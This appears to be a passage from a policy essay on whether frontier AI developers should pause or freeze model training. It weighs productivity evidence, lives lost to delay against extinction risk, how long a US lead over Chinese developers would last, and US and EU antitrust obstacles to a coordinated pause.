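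Better evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers. Some of them received an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats and was built on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and inexperienced workers gained the most. A model far behind today's frontier was therefore useful once somebody had adapted it to a particular job.

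The gains are not automatic. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial was small and tools have improved a great deal since, but it suggests that people can adopt a tool before they have learned when it helps.

A freeze would give organizations time to learn how to use existing models. A hospital that spent a year testing an AI assistant would finish before the developer replaced it, and a company could redesign a department around a model without expecting to redo the work in six months. Other bottlenecks are unrelated to how capable the models are. For example, the software flaws that Mythos Preview found for Project Glasswing piled up because people could not repair them fast enough.

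During a freeze, the public would go without whatever only stronger AI can provide. Amodei began as a biologist, looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and writes in his November essay that he joined the AI field because he thought AI would speed up that work. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. If he is right, a one-year freeze would postpone those advances by about a year, and patients who died in that year would never receive them.

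About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If stronger AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which goes far beyond anything Amodei has forecast, 0.75 percent of the people alive would die because of a year's delay. Counting only lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would save one million people a year, a reduction of about 0.01 points would be enough.

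This favours waiting, provided the wait makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing during the year, or if a less careful developer took the lead, the patients would have died without any gain in safety. The calculation also leaves out illness and poverty that stronger AI might relieve, as well as future generations, whose interests would weigh heavily against taking any risk of extinction.

### Who gains when the ranking freezes?

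Critics say that leading companies favour a pause because they are ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's reputation for safety sets it apart from its rivals and adds to its value, and that evidence of danger also serves as evidence of technical leadership. It points out that Anthropic released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its June post about a joint pause. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research wondered whether the company wanted to protect its position or to slow its competitors while it regrouped.

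Anthropic had offered to stop only if others did, so the June releases are consistent with the post. They also show that the offer did not require the company to give up anything at the time.

Events later in the year fit the charge less well. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as a rough patch for Anthropic, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, nine days after Astra's release. If he wanted to preserve a technical ranking, the timing was poor. Parekh thinks Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI as the leading brand, so Amodei may have had more to protect commercially. But he asked for a slower pace, and he has since rejected the freeze that would protect that position most firmly.

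A freeze would help some companies more than others, no matter who proposed it. It would most help companies with many customers and low serving costs, as well as Google, which could outlast the others in a price war. Companies that had bought chips to catch up and start-ups hoping to enter the market would lose the most. Letting companies that are behind train models up to the level of today's best would remove much of this unfairness.

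The charge therefore concerns how a freeze is designed more than whether the danger is real. A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, but its rivals and the public have good reason not to let it write the rule alone.

### How long would a lead last?

A freeze protects its members' position only while outsiders remain behind. Fudan University argues that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. Very few of these could afford frontier training today, so at first the main competitors outside the freeze would be a few large developers, mostly Chinese. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and develop further.

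Estimates of their lag differ. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Lifland writes that the American lead is "nowhere near" the many years he thinks safety work requires.

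Epoch AI's estimates compare released models, so they leave out anything a leading company keeps for its own staff. They also predate most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The true gap could now be wider.

If the leaders are six months ahead, an outsider is now where they were six months ago. If the leaders then stop, an outsider moving at their former speed catches up in six months, and one moving at half that speed takes twelve. In general, the catch-up time is the lead divided by the outsider's speed as a fraction of the leaders' former speed.

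| Lead when the pause begins | Outsider keeps its speed | Speed halves | Speed falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

After that the outsider sets the frontier, and the members must choose between resuming and watching it pull ahead.

Small slowdowns use up much less of the lead. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

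### Would outsiders slow down without new models to copy?

An outsider might progress half as fast because it could no longer distil newer models. Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, is much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. In Gan's model, the follower slows down for a similar reason once the leader stops.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides some of the clearest evidence of how well distillation works. The company tried two ways of improving a mid-sized model made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. The model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition when trained on answers from the much stronger R1, and 47 percent when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

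The same paper contains evidence that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on distillation. The researchers concluded that going beyond the existing limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and they had worked on both to build R1. Training R1 took far more computing power than a company would need to copy answers. Chinese developers also have their own researchers and read the same published papers as everyone else. This evidence doesn't show what share of their progress comes from distillation, so a halving of speed is an assumption.

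A freeze that keeps existing AI in use adds another problem, because the leaders' best models would stay on sale and an outsider could keep distilling them until it had nearly caught up. On this reasoning, the six-month lead would still vanish in about six months. The outsider would slow down only when it tried to go beyond the frozen frontier, because it would then have no better model to distill.

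Companies could make copying harder by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each can ask and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They could not take back an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. An outsider doing its own research would also still advance, because researchers keep finding better methods without a stronger model to imitate. The need to distill from stronger models might therefore give the members some time before outsiders overtake them, but little reason to expect a lasting lead.

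### China inside or outside the agreement

Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead over China while seeking coordination with it on safety and "holding the line on export controls", the restrictions on selling advanced chips. Outsiders need chips for training no matter how much they learn from other companies' models, so the controls could delay them for longer than a ban on distillation would. But the Chinese government can also see from the controls that the United States intends to stay ahead, which makes a proposal for everyone to stop at their current level look like another way to keep that lead.

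Lifland thinks this order of priorities cannot provide enough time. He criticises Amodei for appearing to believe that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. In his view, no plausible American lead is long enough for that, so China has to agree.

The Fudan analysts agree that a pause would need both the United States and China, but they doubt it could happen. They cite May 2026 agreements under which eight American companies, including OpenAI and Google, put AI on the US military's classified networks. A Chinese inspector would probably not be able to see what happened there. The analysts also expect AI to advance several generations during negotiations, so the agreed limits would be out of date when they took effect. The objection about outdated limits is weaker if the companies stop before the talks begin, as Lifland proposes.

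Senior Chinese officials have supported controls on AI in general terms. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that is unsafe to accelerate without working brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither offered to stop training stronger models, and a country that is behind in AI can sincerely support controls while hoping to apply them later.

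The most concrete step came with President Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The first warning that a laboratory had built something dangerous could come over this hotline and might lead to a joint pause, though the hotline does not commit either side to act on a warning.

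An American pause might also make a deal easier for China to sign. A freeze at the outset would lock in China's lag, but if Chinese developers kept working for six months and caught up, their government could agree to stop without accepting second place. This would require the United States to give up the lead that Amodei wants to keep.

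## Can competing companies lawfully agree to pause?

Under American law, each AI company may pause on its own, and all of them could safely obey a law that ordered a pause. A private agreement to pause together would be very risky and might well be illegal, because antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to build nothing better than today's models, a hospital could keep using its current assistant but could no longer get a more accurate one by switching suppliers. Whatever their motive, the companies would have restricted the supply of better assistants.

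### What the Sherman Act bans

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that competitors made an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court case, for the rule that companies do not break Section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike. If Google DeepMind stopped training because it saw Anthropic stop, and the two had no understanding between them, both would probably be within the law.

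Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court usually applies one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output are normally illegal *per se*, meaning the court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, judges use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If 10 million people subscribe to chatbots and a court finds that a year-long pause made each subscription worth $2 a month less, their losses are 10 million × $2 × 12 = $240 million, and the companies owe $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

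### From pausing alone to a signed pact

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, finds that the legal risk depends on how companies design a pause. A company that pauses alone runs little risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position in the summer of 2026, when each cited its own security incidents as the reason for pausing. OpenAI's charter promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival close to AGI is more legally doubtful. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

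Sharing safety research is usually legally safe too. Felstead expects most joint testing and exchanges of incident reports to survive the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. According to a March 2026 article in Lawfare, giving a rival access to unreleased models may create more legal uncertainty. The legal risk is greatest when companies exchange release dates or pricing plans, since these help rivals avoid competing.

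Verifying a conditional pause could raise antitrust concerns. To confirm that a rival has stopped, a company would want to know what the rival is training and when the model will be ready, which a cartel would also want to know. An outside evaluator who reported only whether each company had stopped would reveal much less.

A signed pact carries the highest risk, because a court could easily see it as a plain limit on output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. These features include firm commitments, duties to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating. A court that found the pact illegal would also refuse to enforce it, so a company that kept its word could not collect the penalty from one that cheated.

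A shared auditor, one of the four versions of coordinated pausing, falls in between. Each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor and none with its rivals. But when one company's model failed a test, the others would have to stop work too, so the contracts together would work like a joint limit on output. Antitrust lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when the companies understand that their rivals are signing similar terms. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests might at least persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The auditor might also qualify as a standards body, to which the rule of reason already applies by statute.

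### Is "we will if they will" an invitation to collude?

A public promise to pause if others pause is structured as an offer. The FTC can act against such offers even when nobody accepts them, because the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. In 2004, the head of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that the company would end a price war if its rival did the same. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

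Anthropic's June statement has a similar structure, since the company said what it expected to do and what its rivals would have to do first. But Valassis spoke about prices and had no evident public purpose, while Anthropic was discussing public safety and addressed governments as well as competitors. Anthropic also left most of the terms of a pause open, which makes the statement weaker as a promise but legally safer. A pledge that named five rivals and a starting date would be more useful for coordination, but it would also be easier to describe as an invitation to collude.

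The FTC could order a company to stop making such offers, but customers cannot sue for damages under the FTC's statute. The legal danger is greater if rivals respond. The Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even if they never discussed it beforehand.

Four chatbot subscribers have already brought such a case, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies largely made their deal on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. They argue that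 slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

The claim looks weak on the public evidence, since neither Amodei nor the three who replied said how much their companies would slow down. A judge following *Twombly* would look for facts suggesting a real agreement. But the plaintiffs sued six days after a few approving posts, and a detailed pledge would give later plaintiffs much more evidence of an agreement.

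Companies are legally safer when they ask the government for a rule that would bind them all. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may lobby together even for laws that would reduce competition. The subscribers say they do not object if the companies ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But the doctrine does not protect a private deal that the companies carry out while they wait for an answer.

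### Does a safety purpose count as a defence?

Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than most people would expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, and the engineers could not ask a court to exempt their profession. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition in their industry was too dangerous.

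Their best reply may come from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal *per se*, but it used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI companies could argue that nobody will be able to sell very powerful AI unless companies first agree on how to make it safe. The comparison is strained because a company can build a model without its rivals' consent, while a football team needs opponents. The NCAA also lost, even under the more lenient test.

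Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. A judge might view a short pause that began when a model failed a test more favorably than an open-ended freeze. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any judge ruled, and the case could take years.

### European law

European Union law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", which covers looser coordination. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for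 Alphabet would be more than $40 billion.

Public statements can carry legal risk in Europe too. The European Commission warns in its 2023 guidelines that a company's public announcement can be part of a concerted practice, for instance when competitors respond with announcements of their own.

EU law has a clearer route to an exemption than Section 1 does. Companies may defend an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A freeze by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last condition. The EU also exempts some joint research, but an agreement to stop research is not joint research.

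### Ways to make a pause lawful

| Route | What it would do | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Explain when the agencies would accept a joint pause | Courts and private plaintiffs could ignore them | An inquiry began in 2026; no sign of new guidelines |
| Business review letter | State whether the Justice Department intends to sue over a specific plan | The department can change its mind | No sign of a request |
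| Exemption by Congress | Protect companies from lawsuits | Companies might use it as cover for collusion | Requested; no sign that Congress has granted one |
| Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence for a voluntary agreement that the president approves | The president has to want it | No sign of any use for a pause |
| A law that requires a pause | Remove the need for an agreement | Congress has to pass it | Bills only |

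The agencies had guidelines on collaboration between competitors for 24 years but withdrew them in December 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to cover AI safety in a new version. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked them to restore a rule that collaborations are presumed lawful if the members together hold no more than 20 percent of the market. That rule would not help the leading AI companies, because their combined share is far larger.

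Existing statutes protect some joint work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a member's products, so Felstead proposes an amendment for short, reviewable safety pauses. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption, modelled on one for cybersecurity, that would let companies exchange information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. This exemption would make a pause easier to verify, but its wording does not clearly cover an agreement to stop training.

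In September, Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An agency could promise not to sue over such talks, but only Congress could protect the companies from lawsuits by their customers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

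Proposals for an antitrust exemption have met strong resistance. The administration suspects the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. But the idea has had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

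Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of a scheme gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it. A company that joined a pause because the White House had praised the idea could still lose an antitrust case.

A binding law would work better, since a company that obeys it has not conspired with anyone. Amodei's proposed waiting period would need no antitrust exemption if Congress imposed it on every frontier developer. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown with less antitrust risk if Congress gave a federal agency power over its decisions. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange partly because a federal regulator supervised them. A treaty with China would also raise fewer antitrust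 problems than a deal among American companies, because governments would probably carry it out through binding laws.

### Is antitrust an excuse?

Some critics think the companies are using antitrust law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller, a practising lawyer, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

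Most of the anonymous antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the *Engineers* case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

Just Security, giving the companies' side of the argument, says that AI research moves quickly and often without formal contracts, so the protection for joint research is generally unavailable. The agencies can take months to answer a request for advice, by which time the safety problem may have changed. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, as wanting to ensure that companies "aren't running afoul of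 information-sharing and collaboration".

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Antitrust law is a good reason not to sign a private pact that limits what each company may build, but a poor excuse for refusing to pause alone, admit evaluators or share safety research. Agency delay is also a weaker excuse for not agreeing to a pause than for not cooperating on an urgent security problem, since companies could seek advice long before they needed to stop. Felstead sees no legal barrier to asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, and suggests that companies may fear an unclear answer or an investigation. A company serious about its conditional promise could submit a draft agreement now.
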